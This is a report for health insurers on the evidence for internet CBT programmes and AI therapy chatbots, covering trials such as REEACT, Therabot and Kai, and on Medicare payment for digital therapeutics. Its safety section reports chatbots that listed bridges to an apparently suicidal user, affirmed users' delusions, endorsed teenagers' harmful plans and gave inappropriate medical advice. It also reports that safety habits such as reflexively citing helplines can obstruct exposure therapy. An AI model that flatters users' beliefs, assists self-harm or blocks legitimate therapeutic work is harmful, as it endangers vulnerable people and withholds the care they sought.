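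*Internet-based Cognitive Behavioral Therapy for Depression* (Karyotaki, Efthimiou, Sanz and colleagues, 2021) had better data for studying which patients need guidance, because it used individual patient records from many trials, while most meta-analyses use only published averages. It also used a network meta-analysis, which can compare two treatments that no trial has tested against each other, as long as trials have tested both against the same third option.

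Guidance made more difference for people with moderate or severe depression. For people with mild symptoms, or symptoms too slight for a diagnosis, unguided programmes worked about as well as guided ones. This result is useful to insurers because the PHQ-9 questionnaire can sort patients by severity at almost no cost.

*Current state of scientific evidence on Internet-based interventions* summarises two earlier analyses by Karyotaki's group. In 13 trials of self-guided CBT with 3,876 participants, the effect size for depression was 0.27. In 24 trials of guided CBT with 4,889 participants, the odds of remission were 2.41 times as high as in the control groups. If 25 of 100 patients would recover without a guided programme, about 45 would recover with one. People with more severe symptoms were slightly more likely to recover after treatment, which suggests that guided programmes can help more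 than the mildest cases.

### Internet CBT compared with face-to-face therapy

Few trials have compared software directly with a therapist, but their results are fairly encouraging. *Computer Therapy for the Anxiety and Depressive Disorders Is Effective* (2010) pooled five trials with 567 patients who had depression or panic disorder. Computerised CBT did slightly better, with an effect size of 0.09 and a confidence interval from 0.34 better to 0.17 worse. A shortfall of 0.17 would be less than one point on the PHQ-9 depression scale, so this is evidence that the results are similar, not just a failure to find a difference.

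But the patients in the computer groups still had therapists. Where the trials recorded it, therapists spent 50% to 79% less time on each patient with depression and 35% to 70% less on each with panic disorder. At $100 a session, the cost of a therapist's time for the office worker's ten sessions would fall from $1,000 to between $210 and $500, plus the price of the software. This is a good saving, but much smaller than the one from software alone.

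*Psychological Treatment of Depression in Primary Care* (2019) describes a larger network analysis of 155 studies of CBT for depression, which found no significant differences between individual therapy, group therapy, telephone therapy and guided self-help. Here too, a professional supported the patients who worked through the material on their own.

Other reviewers were more cautious. *Internet-Delivered Psychological Treatments for Mood and Anxiety Disorders* (2014) concluded that there was too little evidence to call internet CBT non-inferior to face-to-face treatment, because most of the head-to-head trials were not designed to test that. Hedman, Andersson and colleagues (2011) did use a non-inferiority design in *Internet-Based Cognitive Behavior Therapy vs. Cognitive Behavioral Group Therapy*, assigning 64 people with social anxiety disorder to internet CBT and 62 to group CBT at a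 psychiatric clinic. A trial of that size can usually rule out only differences of about half a standard deviation or more, and a gap that size is larger than the average app's whole benefit over no treatment.

There is reasonably good evidence that guided internet CBT works as well as face-to-face therapy, at least for depression and some anxiety disorders. This evidence does not apply to apps that patients use alone.

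### The British precedent

Britain began paying for CBT software about twenty years ago. In 2002 the National Institute for Health and Clinical Excellence (NICE), which advises the NHS on which treatments to provide, did not recommend computerised CBT. NICE's *Computerised cognitive behaviour therapy for depression and anxiety* records that the institute then reviewed five packages and in 2006 recommended two: Beating the Blues, for mild and moderate depression, and FearFighter, for panic and phobias.

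Digital Health's *NICE backs computerised cognitive behaviour therapy* reports that NICE had doubts about the evidence on how patients responded, longer-term outcomes and quality of life. NICE asked for trials by independent researchers, but the NHS did not wait for them. Local NHS purchasers soon had a deadline for being able to offer one of the two programmes, according to Digital Health's *Guidance on computerised CBT launched*. In 2009 NICE went further and endorsed computerised CBT in general as an early treatment for depression, provided that a product met its quality criteria. The independent trial, REEACT, began recruiting patients only that August.

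*Computerised cognitive behaviour therapy (cCBT) as treatment for depression in primary care* (Gilbody, Littlewood and colleagues, 2015) reports a trial of 691 adults from 83 general practices in England. All scored at least 10 on the PHQ-9, and the average was nearly 17. A computer randomly assigned each patient to usual care from a family doctor (GP), usual care plus Beating the Blues, or usual care plus MoodGYM, a free Australian programme. Technicians tried to phone patients in the software groups every week to encourage them and solve technical problems.

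| | Usual GP care | With Beating the Blues | With MoodGYM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients assigned | 239 | 210 | 242 |
| Opened the programme | – | 83% | 77% |
| Median sessions completed | – | 2 of 8 | 1 of 6 |
| Still depressed at 4 months | 44% | 50% | 49% |
| Still depressed at 12 months | 40% | 35% | 30% |
| Still depressed at 24 months | 39% | 42% | 34% |

Neither programme had helped at four months, the date the researchers had chosen for the main result. MoodGYM users did better at 12 months, but the difference was no longer significant by 24 months.

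Gilbody and colleagues designed the trial to detect a gap of 15 percentage points, so it may have been too small to detect a narrower one. The average scores are more informative. At four months, the confidence intervals allowed for a benefit of at most about 0.5 PHQ-9 points from Beating the Blues and 1.1 from MoodGYM, both below the 1.4 points that the average app might achieve against a control group.

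A better objection is that patients hardly used the software. Gilbody and colleagues attribute the result to low use rather than to the content of the programmes, which had worked in trials led by their developers. They also warn against applying the result to programmes that offer much more guidance. In addition, 19% of the usual-care group reported using computerised CBT, which would tend to hide a benefit. Whether a treatment fails or patients don't use it matters a great deal to a researcher, but an insurer has less reason to care unless it can get its members to use the software more than these patients did.

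The trial also tested whether MoodGYM, which is free, was non-inferior to the commercial programme Beating the Blues, with a margin of 15 percentage points. The researchers thought this margin acceptable because patients who did not respond could move on to other care. MoodGYM met this margin in the main analysis but not in one of the secondary analyses. Since the typical patient completed one or two sessions, this is weak evidence that the two programmes are equally good treatments, but it does suggest that the NHS gained little by paying for Beating the Blues.

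The patients' medical records also provide weak evidence that the software may have replaced some therapy. Over 12 months, 13% of the usual-care group used the NHS's main talking therapy service, compared with 5% of those offered Beating the Blues and 7% of those offered MoodGYM. The difference could easily be due to chance. Slightly more patients in the software groups saw a counsellor, and Gilbody and colleagues describe the use of services as similar across the groups. Still, a payer running its own trial should measure therapy referrals as well as symptoms.

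NICE's guidelines still endorsed both programmes when the results came out in 2015, nine years after the first recommendation. Gilbody's team later compared guided with unguided software. The guided patients had less depression at four months but not at 12 months, according to *Self-directed Technology-Based Therapeutic Methods for Adult Patients Receiving Mental Health Services*.

### Dropout and missing patients

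Patients in trials often use software more than ordinary patients do. In *Wish You Were Here*, Karin, Dear and colleagues (2018) studied 820 people from three Australian trials of internet CBT, 59% of whom had completed all five lessons. In the British REEACT trial, only 16% to 18% of those who started a programme finished it. The Australian patients had applied for internet treatment and trained clinicians phoned them, whereas many of the British patients had answered a letter from their GP's practice. A payer that sends an app to every member with a high PHQ-9 score should probably expect a completion rate closer to the British one.

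People who stop using an app rarely fill in the last questionnaire, which can make the app look better than it is. Suppose 100 people try one. The 72 who answer the last questionnaire improve by six points on average, and the other 28 improve by two. The true average is just under five points, but a researcher who counts only the replies will report six. The comparison group loses people too, so some of the error cancels out. However, Kraiss and colleagues found average dropout of 28.0% in the app groups and 23.7% in the comparison groups, and judged that fewer than half of the trials had a low risk of bias from dropout.

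In a study by Karin and colleagues, 138 of 820 patients did not return their questionnaires at the end of treatment. These patients had started with worse depression than those who did (an average PHQ-9 score of 13.9 compared with 11.9), and only 14.5% of them had finished the lessons. The researchers reached 55 of them three months later and compared their actual scores with estimates from various statistical methods. Methods that did not adjust for how ill patients had been or how much treatment they had used gave symptom estimates between 32% too low and 70% too high. Methods that adjusted for both came within 8% of the actual scores. Payers could ask vendors which kind of method they used.

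### Who is missing from the trials, and who gets worse

Some patients never enter these trials. Gilbody and colleagues excluded people whose GPs knew they were actively suicidal, those with psychotic symptoms, women with postnatal depression and the recently bereaved. Only 29 of their 691 patients were over 65. *Screening for depression in primary care*, which draws on the same trial, reports that 95% of participants were White. The Australian researchers referred anyone with the top score on the PHQ-9's self-harm question to another service. People who have difficulty reading English are probably rare in such trials too, because the programmes rely heavily on text.

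These exclusions are sensible in a trial, but an insurer's members include the kinds of people the researchers turned away. Kulke's review also provides some direct evidence against relying on an app for suicidal patients. It found that standalone apps had no significant effect on suicidal thoughts or self-injury.

Apps don't seem to make many people worse than they would otherwise be. *Effects of a Self-Guided Transdiagnostic Smartphone App on Patient Empowerment* (2023) describes a trial with 1,045 participants. At follow-up, depression had clearly worsened in 9% of the app group and 10.1% of the control group. But only 40% of the app group supplied data, compared with 59% of the controls, so the true rates could be quite different. Roughly 3% to 10% of patients in ordinary psychotherapy also get worse, according to *Bridging the gap from medical to psychological safety assessment*.

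Researchers may also undercount harm. *The Safety of Digital Mental Health Interventions* examined seven studies that reported no adverse events and found that all seven had recorded events such as worsening symptoms without classing them as adverse. Even if harm is equally common with apps and therapists, a therapist has a chance to notice that a patient is getting worse and change the treatment. With an unguided app, that may depend on the patient filling in another questionnaire.

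### Which patients could start with an app

An insurer could reasonably offer an unguided CBT app first to an adult with a PHQ-9 score of 5 to 9 and no thoughts of self-harm. *Internet-Based Cognitive Behavioral Therapy for Depression* found that guidance adds little for mild symptoms. Many of these patients would otherwise get no treatment, but the app's benefit would probably be small, so the insurer should still let them see a therapist if they ask.

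At scores of 10 or above, the evidence supports starting with a guided programme but not with an app alone. The guide should be trained to discuss the exercises and notice when a patient is getting worse, since REEACT's technicians mostly offered encouragement and achieved little. Someone also needs to check within the first few weeks whether the patient is using the programme. Trials of stepped care address when to move these patients to the next step of treatment. Requiring patients to try the programme before seeing a therapist becomes harder to justify as scores rise towards 20 and above.

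The trials give insurers no basis for starting a suicidal or psychotic patient on an app. There is too little evidence about older people, and probably about people who struggle with written English, to steer them towards apps by default, though some may well prefer an app.

The office worker, who scored 13, could start with a guided programme. Kaiser's e-visit would probably have sent her to one, Meru Health, so the e-visit looks more defensible than the union suggests, if members get their therapist sessions and the programme's own results are good. Her employer would still pay for several hours of a clinician's time.

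## What trials and safety tests of AI chatbots show

A guided CBT programme saves only part of a therapist's fee, because someone still has to guide the patient. An AI chatbot could save most of the rest if it did the guide's job well, by answering questions, noticing when an exercise isn't helping and suggesting another. Researchers have started to test this, but most trials have been small and short, and few have compared the chatbot with a human therapist.

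### Why an old trial may not describe the current product

Unlike a scripted CBT app, an AI chatbot can respond to the office worker's actual problem, such as a manager who criticises her in meetings. This is its main advantage as a treatment, though it's unclear how well chatbots use it. Researchers at Aarhus University in Denmark observed 65 students in full CBT sessions with a language model. The model could conduct a basic session but struggled to adapt to the individual, according to PsyPost's *Study finds AI chatbots can conduct basic therapy sessions*.

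The drawback is that a reviewer could approve 1,000 sample conversations and the next patient might still get a reply unlike any of them.

A vendor can also replace an app's language model, or quickly rewrite the model's instructions, without changing the app's name. The instructions alone seem to affect users' symptoms. Sahab, Haqbeen and colleagues (2025), in *Conversational AI Agents for Mental Well-Being*, assigned 60 Afghan women to GPT-4 with instructions to be empathetic and non-judgmental, to GPT-4 without them, or to a waiting list. Depression and anxiety fell significantly more in the group whose chatbot had the instructions. This is weak evidence, because each group had only about 20 people.

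Researchers tested a scripted version of the eating disorder chatbot Tessa in a six-month trial with 700 women at high risk of an eating disorder. The trial is one of 39 that Sohn, Ha and colleagues reviewed in *Systematic review and meta analysis of chatbots*. The US National Eating Disorders Association later offered Tessa to the public, but took it down in 2023 after users reported that it was advising them to count calories and weigh themselves every week. By then, the company that ran Tessa had added generative AI to the scripted product, so a payer that relied on the trial would have had evidence about different software.

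Most updates probably improve a chatbot, so an old trial could understate how good it has become. But an insurer can't tell from the trial whether the chatbot has since improved or worsened. It would at least need to know which version the researchers tested, and to see safety tests of the version its members will use.

### The Therabot trial

The best-known trial of an AI chatbot tested Therabot. The psychiatrist Michael Heinz and the psychologist Nicholas Jacobson began building it at Dartmouth College in 2019, according to VTDigger's *Can a chatbot be a responsible therapist?* (2026). For *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment*, Heinz, Mackin, Trudeau and others used advertisements on Meta's platforms to recruit 210 adults who had major depression, generalised anxiety or a high risk of an eating disorder. They gave 106 of the participants Therabot, with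 daily prompts to use it for four weeks, and put the other 104 on a waiting list.

Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* (2025) reported that symptoms of depression fell by an average of 51% among people who used the chatbot, Therabot. People on the waiting list also improved. After four weeks, PHQ-9 scores among participants with depression had fallen by 6.1 points with Therabot and 2.6 points on the waiting list. The difference of 3.5 points is an effect size of more than 0.8, about three times the average for mental health apps. Anxiety and worries about weight and eating also improved more with Therabot.

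This is an impressive result for four weeks of using software, and it is the best reason to take AI chatbots seriously as a treatment. But Sohn and colleagues note that staff stepped in 15 times because of concerns about a participant's safety, such as suicidal thoughts, and 13 times to correct inappropriate replies, such as medical advice. That is more than one intervention for every four users, although a few people may account for several each. The researchers therefore tested Therabot together with a team that watched its conversations, which is different from what a payer would get by buying only the software.

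The other main limit is that the trial compared Therabot with a waiting list, so it doesn't show how the chatbot compares with ten sessions of therapy. Therabot's developers also ran the trial, and developers tend to get better results than independent researchers do, as happened in Britain with Beating the Blues. The use Heinz described to VTDigger would supplement a therapist rather than replace one. In his example, a patient leaves a therapy session with an assignment and the chatbot helps with it.

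### Average effects in later trials

Three meta-analyses from 2026 found average benefits well below Therabot's. The last row gives Linardon and colleagues' figures for apps of all kinds. Positive numbers mean that people using the software did better than the comparison group.

| Source | What it pooled | Effect on depression | Effect on anxiety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sohn and colleagues | 39 trials, mostly of scripted chatbots | 0.31 | 0.28 |
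| Yesil | 20 trials of generative AI | 0.21 | 0.14 (not significant) |
| *The effectiveness of AI-based cognitive behavioral therapy chatbots* | 10 trials for depression, 8 for anxiety | 0.40 | 0.03 (not significant) |
| Linardon and colleagues | 176 trials of apps | 0.28 | 0.26 |

The row on generative AI matters most here. It comes from *Generative AI Fails to Prove Standalone Therapy Value* (Yesil, 2026), which summarizes a meta-analysis in the *Journal of Medical Internet Research*. An effect of 0.21 is about one point on the PHQ-9, and under a stricter statistical method, the confidence interval for depression includes zero. The reviewers rated 14 of the 20 trials at high risk of bias and only two at low risk. Few trials followed patients for longer than three months.

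Only eight of the trials that Sohn and colleagues reviewed used generative AI, and the average effect in those eight was not significant either. Eight trials may be too few to detect an effect. Still, none of these analyses gives a payer a reason to pay more for an AI chatbot than for a scripted app.

More encouragingly, Sohn and colleagues found an effect size of 0.64 for depression in trials with clinical patients, compared with 0.34 in people with milder symptoms and 0.07 in people without notable symptoms. They warn that very depressed people tend to improve anyway, but that seems unlikely to explain much of the gap, because patients in the comparison groups should have improved too. However, some of the "clinical" patients had diabetes, insomnia or chronic pain rather than a diagnosis of depression, so the 0.64 is hard to apply to the office worker.

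Other trials suggest that AI chatbots are better at keeping people engaged than at improving their symptoms. McFadyen, Habicht and colleagues (2026), in *Increasing engagement with cognitive-behavioral therapy (CBT) using generative AI*, gave 540 adults either the Limbic Care chatbot or PDF workbooks for six weeks. The chatbot group used their materials 2.4 times as often and for 3.8 times as long, but symptoms improved about equally in both groups. People who used the chatbot's personalised features had larger reductions in anxiety, but they chose to use them, so they may have been more motivated to begin with. Shroff (2026), in *AI health chatbot shows no benefit for perinatal anxiety or depression*, reports that a chatbot did not help women with these conditions around the time of childbirth.

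A payer might also offer a chatbot to patients who are waiting for a therapist. *Real-World Testing of an Artificial Intelligence Conversational Agent* describes a London trial of this approach using Wysa, a largely scripted chatbot. The researchers screened 2,161 NHS patients, randomised 76 and lost touch with 30 of them. Average depression scores changed by 2.62 points with Wysa and 2.59 points without it, but the trial was too small to rule out a useful benefit. Of the 625 patients the researchers invited, 99 agreed to take part, which suggests that few patients on a waiting list will take up the offer of a chatbot.

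### Comparisons with human therapists

In the largest trial against human therapy, researchers in Israel tested Kai, a chatbot that people use through text messages. The trial compared Kai with group therapy and a waiting list among 995 university students with psychological distress. *Efficacy of a Conversational AI Agent for Psychiatric Symptoms* (Shoshani, 2026) reports that students who used Kai improved on anxiety, depression and well-being. According to ConsultantLive's *Conversational AI Anxiety Matches Group Therapy Outcomes*, anxiety scores after 12 weeks were 2.17 points lower with Kai than with group therapy. Among students who began with clinical levels of anxiety, 57.9% of the Kai group no longer had clinical levels, compared with 14.4% of the group therapy group.

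Kai reduced anxiety more than group therapy did, but its lead over the waiting list was almost the same, at 2.15 points, so group therapy seems to have done nothing for anxiety. Beating an ineffective treatment is little evidence of how Kai would compare with a good therapist. The depression result is more informative. Kai and group therapy had similar results, and *Attachment, loneliness, and social support* (2026), by Shoshani, Gurfinkel and colleagues, found that group therapy did reduce depression by the end of treatment. That paper covers 977 students and has nearly the same design, so the two papers may describe many of the same people. It also found that Kai's advantage on anxiety lasted for three more months.

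Kai also had human backup. A support team is on call at all hours, and the system alerts it to signs of acute distress, according to a news release on EurekAlert. The researchers think the chatbot is probably best as "an adjunct or early intervention tool", according to Psychiatric News' *Conversational AI May Help Reduce Anxiety in Young Adults*.

Limbic compared its software with individual therapists only on skill. Limbic's *A Cognitive Layer Architecture to Support Large-Language Model Performance in Psychotherapy Interactions* describes 227 people who each had a session with an ordinary language model, the same model plus Limbic's software, or a licensed CBT therapist. Twenty-two clinicians rated the transcripts without knowing which type of session each came from. The company concludes that AI can match or exceed the highest levels of human performance. A high rating for one session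 is promising, but it doesn't show that patients recover or stay in treatment.

The best test of a supervised AI service is a Swedish trial, *AI-generated vs. human therapist feedback in internet-based CBT for social anxiety disorder* (Hlynsson, Andersson and Carlbring, 2026), which randomised 263 adults with social anxiety. Most took a nine-week online course and got written feedback on their homework about once a week. A therapist wrote the feedback for half of these patients, while for the rest an OpenAI model drafted it and a licensed psychologist checked it before sending. The researchers also misled some patients about who had written the feedback, to test whether believing it came from an AI made treatment less effective, and found no sign that it did.

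Patients with AI feedback ended 1.15 points worse on a 68-point scale than those with feedback from a therapist, with a confidence interval from 3.62 points better to 5.91 points worse. The interval extends past the researchers' non-inferiority margin of 3.32 points, so the trial did not show that AI feedback was non-inferior. They had planned for 480 patients but stopped early, which left only a 50% to 60% chance of showing non-inferiority if it existed. They estimate a 17% chance that AI feedback is meaningfully worse than a therapist's and a 4% chance that it is meaningfully better.

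Another comparison in the same trial should probably worry a payer more, because patients who took the course without feedback did about as well as those who had it. If the feedback added nothing, AI and human feedback would look equally good however bad the AI was. But only 20 of the 44 patients without feedback answered the last questionnaire, so the trial can't show whether feedback helped, either. Hlynsson and colleagues also switched to a newer model, GPT-5.1, after the first weeks, so the evidence covers two models, and most of it is about one of them.

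The psychologist did not change any of the AI messages, but the trial was too small to show that a payer could do without the psychologist. The 88 patients would have received at most about 800 messages over nine weeks. Even if none of those needed correcting, the true rate of faulty messages could plausibly be as high as one in 260. At that rate, a service sending one message a week to each of 10,000 patients would send nearly 40 faulty messages every week.

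Weaker evidence also supports using AI alongside therapists. Medical Device Network describes a study of 244 patients in NHS group therapy, in which those who used Limbic Care between sessions attended 42% more sessions than those who did not. But the researchers did not assign patients at random, and the patients who used the app may have been more likely to attend anyway.

### How chatbots respond to people in danger

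To test safety, researchers usually send a chatbot the kind of message that someone in trouble might write, and have clinicians judge the reply. Because no patient is at risk, researchers can test the worst cases.

In 2025 Ryan McBain and colleagues at RAND asked ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini 30 questions about suicide, 100 times each. ChatGPT and Claude never directly answered the questions that clinicians had rated most dangerous. All three chatbots were inconsistent on questions of intermediate risk, which is a harder problem because people often ask about suicide indirectly.

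Jared Moore and colleagues at Stanford tested how chatbots and licensed therapists responded to messages from imaginary users the same year. In one message, a user mentions having lost his job and then asks about tall bridges nearby, and some chatbots simply listed bridges. Other messages showed delusions, hallucinations, mania or obsessive thoughts. The therapists responded appropriately 93% of the time, and commercial therapy chatbots less than 60%. Some chatbots went along with the delusions, probably because developers train language models partly on what users like to hear.

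Chatbots' tendency to agree can also endanger users who don't have psychosis. Andrew Clark, a psychiatrist in Boston, posed as distressed teenagers and proposed harmful or unwise plans to ten chatbots that offer therapy or companionship. The chatbots endorsed the plans in 19 of 60 cases, and none opposed every plan.

These tests mostly use short exchanges, but some users talk to chatbots for hours. In August 2025 OpenAI acknowledged that ChatGPT's safeguards could become less reliable in long conversations. That month the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had died by suicide after months of conversations with ChatGPT, sued the company, which denies responsibility. *AI Safety Training Can be Clinically Harmful* (2026) cites an experiment that simulated longer contact, using software to play emotionally vulnerable users who talked to popular character chatbots. In 34.4% of those interactions,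 the simulated user's mental health got measurably worse. That rate may not apply to a product built for care, because character chatbots are designed for entertainment and it is unclear how well simulated users predict real ones.

Developers have reduced some of these failures. In October 2025 OpenAI reported that an updated GPT-5 responded as intended in 91% of difult test conversations about suicide and self-harm, up from 77% for the previous version, and that it was more than 95% reliable in long conversations. OpenAI designed and scored these tests itself, but it chose conversations that were likely to go wrong, so the failure rate in ordinary use should be much lower than 9%. Developers have since released newer models, and they generally replace a model before independent researchers can publish a test of it, so an insurer will rarely find an outside test of the model its members would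 use.

The habits that make a general chatbot safer can get in the way of therapy, as the title of the paper *AI Safety Training Can be Clinically Harmful* suggests. The paper tested four models on 250 scenarios from prolonged exposure, a treatment for trauma in which patients deliberately revisit distressing memories, and on 146 CBT exercises, 29 of which were made more severe. A chatbot that responds to every sign of distress with a helpline number would be close to useless for exposure therapy, where some distress is part of the treatment.

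It matters a good deal whether a product is built for care, but calling it a therapy chatbot guarantees very little. Therabot and Kai both had people ready to step in. The commercial therapy chatbots in Moore's test also claimed to offer support, but they did badly. A payer can learn almost nothing from the evidence for Therabot about another app with the same purpose, and even less about ChatGPT, which most people seem to use.

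### How many patients it takes to detect a rare harm

The trials and the safety tests can both be right, because chatbots may make most users slightly better and a few much worse. The trials are poorly suited to detecting those few. Hlynsson and colleagues excluded people with a significant risk of suicide and anyone who scored 20 or more on the PHQ-9, but an insurer that puts a chatbot on its website doesn't screen anyone out. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. With 800 million users, that is 1.2 million people a week.

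Suppose a chatbot seriously harms one patient in 1,000, for example by encouraging a suicide attempt. The chance of seeing at least one case among n patients who use it is:

chance of at least one case = 1 − 0.999ⁿ

If a harm affects one in 1,000 users, a trial with 106 chatbot users, like Therabot's, has a 10% chance of including even one case. Raising the chance to 95% takes about 3,000 users. The eight generative AI trials that Sohn and colleagues reviewed had about 1,550 participants in total, including those who got no chatbot. Trials can also miss harms that researchers don't look for, and 23 of the 39 trials in that review reported no systematic safety data.

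A single suicide attempt by a chatbot user also doesn't show that the chatbot caused it, because some depressed people attempt suicide without using one. To test whether the chatbot raises the risk, researchers need a comparison group. If one patient in 1,000 would have a crisis without the chatbot and two would with it, researchers need about 23,500 patients in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If the rates are ten and eleven per 1,000, they need about 163,000 in each group.

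Today's trials would also miss the benefit if a chatbot prevented one suicide attempt per 1,000 users by being available at three in the morning. Nobody knows whether the harm or the benefit is larger. According to SmarterArticles' *The Unproven Cure* (2026), an August 2026 review by Alexander Diel, John Torous and others covered 119 papers and listed 22 kinds of mental health harm from chatbots, but the reviewers could not say how often the main problems occur.

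A payer could reduce the risk by copying Therabot's monitoring, but this would take a lot of staff time. If 50,000 members used a chatbot and needed help from staff as often as Therabot's users did, staff would have to step in about 13,000 times, and they would first have to find those conversations among all the others. Newer models probably need fewer corrections, but staff will still need to respond when people mention suicide.

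Large insurers are among the few organisations that could run a trial of the necessary size. An insurer with several million members already receives claims for emergency visits and hospital stays. It could offer a chatbot to a randomly chosen half of its eligible members first, without taking away anyone's therapist, and use these claims to compare the two halves a year later.

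## Paying for digital therapeutics

An insurer that offers a chatbot must first decide how to pay for it. Software fits badly into systems built to pay for clinicians. Medicare bases its fees mainly on the labour and materials in a service, but most of an app's cost comes before the first patient uses it, and each extra patient adds little. The Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs Medicare, has worked on this problem for years. In July 2026 it was still proposing interim solutions, according to a summary by the law firm Ropes & Gray, *CMS Issues Proposed Calendar Year 2027 Payment Rules* (2026).

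The way a payer pays also affects whether software supplements a clinician or replaces one.

| What the payer pays for | Example | Likely effect |
|---|---|---|
| Software used during a clinician's treatment | Medicare's device codes | Supplements, because the payer pays for both |
| A course of software, with or without other treatment | Germany's app directory | Could go either way |
| A yearly licence covering all members | Many apps that employers buy | Favours replacement, because extra users cost nothing |
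| A fixed sum per patient, which the provider can spend on staff or software | Some contracts with health systems | Favours replacement, because the provider keeps what it saves |

Suppose an employer with 5,000 workers buys an app licence at $2 per worker per month, a hypothetical but plausible price. It pays $120,000 a year whether 50 people use the app or 2,000. Sending a worker to the app therefore adds no cost, while ten therapy sessions might cost the employer $540. The employer would have much less reason to steer workers to the app if it instead paid $400 for each person who started using it.

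### Medicare's three codes

Since January 2025, Medicare has had three billing codes for what it calls digital mental health treatment devices. For example, a psychiatrist treating a 70-year-old woman for depression might include a CBT app in her treatment plan to help her between appointments. The practice buys access to the app, shows her how to use it, and bills G0552, which covers the device and this first instruction. The next month, the psychiatrist spends 20 minutes reviewing her entries and discussing them with her, and bills G0553. If this takes another 20 minutes in the same month, the practice adds G0554.

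The biller has to be a physician or another practitioner who may diagnose, evaluate and treat mental disorders, according to Fierce Healthcare's *CMS puts forward meager offering for digital health* (2024). The law firm DLA Piper (2025) lists four conditions for payment:

1. The FDA has cleared, approved or otherwise authorised the device.
2. The practitioner who bills has paid for it.
3. The device accompanies the practitioner's own services and an ongoing course of treatment under a plan of care.
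4. The patient has a diagnosed mental health condition, though someone else may have made the diagnosis.

A practice therefore can't bill these codes for a general chatbot or for a wellness app that the patient downloaded herself. A technology company also can't sell an app directly to patients and bill Medicare for it.

The third condition does the most to prevent substitution. Medicare pays for the software only if a clinician is also treating the patient, which rules out full replacement. But the conditions don't seem to set a minimum number of appointments, so they leave room for partial replacement. A psychiatrist who used to see the woman every two weeks could give her the app, see her every two months and still have an ongoing plan of care.

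The fees give clinicians little reason to supervise apps. Fierce Healthcare put G0553 and G0554, which each cover 20 minutes, at roughly $21.67 each in 2025, or $65 for an hour of work. This may be too low, because it is only 0.67 of Medicare's "relative value units" multiplied by the dollar value of a unit that year, and a full fee normally includes further units for the costs of running a practice. The remote monitoring code on which CMS modelled G0553 paid about $50. Even at that rate, an hour of supervising apps would bring in $150, slightly less than the $154.29 that Medicare then paid a psychologist for an hour of therapy.

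### Why few clinicians bill them

CMS did not set a national price for the device itself. It had received only four invoices from interested parties, with widely varying prices, so it left pricing to the regional contractors that process Medicare claims. A practice that paid $300 for an app and was reimbursed $200 would lose $100. At the rate reported by Fierce Healthcare, a clinician would have to bill nearly five blocks of time to bring in that amount.

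Claims data show limited use so far, according to the trade publication HealthLeaders, which gives no count. It quotes a blog post blaming the contractors. The post argues that many makers of digital therapeutics don't know how to approach a contractor for a price, and that the practitioners who are supposed to bill for the products are even less likely to know. In the 2026 fee rule, CMS committed to clarifying G0552 billing with its contractors and left open the possibility of setting a national price in a later year, according to the American Telemedicine Association's *DTx Commercialization and Reimbursement*.

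The Peterson Health Technology Institute, a non-profit that evaluates digital health products, told CMS that devices for anxiety and depression could reduce Medicare's net spending if they were priced at $270 or less each, an estimate from its own budget model (PHTI, 2025). If a device is an addition to therapy, the savings have to come from changes such as fewer hospital visits or a shorter course of treatment. A shorter course could mean that the patient recovered sooner, or that her psychiatrist handed part of the treatment to the app.

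CMS doesn't reduce the payment if the patient stops using the software. This is reasonable, because people with mental illness often stop and restart treatment and a clinic can't do much about it. But patients in the British REEACT trial typically completed one or two sessions, and at that rate Medicare would often pay for a full course that the patient had barely begun. Remote monitoring of physical conditions has a related problem. Federal inspectors found that about 43% of the Medicare patients enrolled in it did not get at least one of the three parts of the service (the setup, the device and the treatment management). According to Ropes & Gray's summary, this is one reason CMS is considering a single monthly payment.

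### The 2026 and 2027 fee rules

For 2026, CMS extended the three codes to devices for attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD). CMS's *Medicare Physician Fee Schedule Final Rule Summary* keeps the same restriction, describing the devices as "an adjunct to clinician supervised ongoing behavioral health care". The practical effect is probably small, because Medicare mostly covers people over 65. The best-known ADHD device, EndeavorRx, is a video game developed for children, though an adult version exists.

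CMS was also considering a bigger change. It asked whether it should pay separately for other digital tools that practitioners use as part of a mental health treatment plan. PHTI supports covering tools for anxiety and depression that don't need FDA clearance. CMS was still reviewing the replies when it issued the 2026 rule, according to the law firm Hooper Lundy. If CMS decides to pay for such tools, a clinician might be able to bill for an AI chatbot that the FDA hasn't cleared. The main safeguard left against using the chatbot instead of therapy would be the requirement that it be part of a treatment plan.

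The best-publicised mental health change in the 2027 rule, which CMS completed in November 2026, funds care provided by people rather than software. Medicare will pay significantly more for collaborative care, in which a primary care team treats patients with advice from a psychiatric consultant, according to Psychiatric News' *Collaborative Care Gets a Boost in New Fee Schedule* (2026). CMS is also setting up national payment for health and well-being coaching and raising what it pays for behavioural health assessments. Collaborative care gives insurers an alternative to software for treating more patients with few psychiatrists.

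CMS had proposed that only a practice's own employees could provide remote monitoring, which would have shut out companies that supply the staff. Vaidya (2026) reports in *CMS postpones RPM payment halt for 2 years* that, after protests from the virtual care industry, CMS postponed the end of payments for outsourced monitoring until 2029. This affects guided apps because an outside company often employs the guides. CMS argued that outsourcing can "fragment care". That is a fair worry, but a small practice with no employee to spare may be able to offer a guided programme only through an outside company.

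Medicare now also recognises "software as a medical service" as a payment category. The proposal covered 36 hospital outpatient codes, including some for software that analyses laboratory tests, and has little direct relevance to therapy.

Accountable care organisations are groups of doctors and hospitals that share the savings when Medicare spends less than expected on their patients. From April 2027, approved groups may reduce or waive what patients pay for many services. A group could make therapy free, or it could waive the patient's share only for cheaper services, which would steer patients away from therapy. The groups must also meet quality standards, but a score based mostly on diabetes and blood pressure would probably not reflect a small decline in mental health care.

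### Why Pear Therapeutics failed

In 2017, reSET, a 12-week programme for substance use disorders made by the Boston company Pear Therapeutics, became the first software that the FDA authorised as a prescription treatment for a disorder. Pear later added programmes for opioid addiction and insomnia, and some state Medicaid programmes, including those of Massachusetts and Oklahoma, agreed to pay for Pear products. The company went public in December 2021 at a valuation of about $1.6 billion, but it filed for bankruptcy in April 2023 and its assets sold for about $6 million.

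By Pear's own figures, clinicians wrote about 45,000 prescriptions for its products in 2022, so demand from clinicians was not the main problem. Patients filled roughly half of these prescriptions, and insurers paid for about two-fifths of those filled. Pear was therefore paid for roughly one prescription in five. Its revenue that year was about $12.7 million, and its operating costs were well over $100 million.

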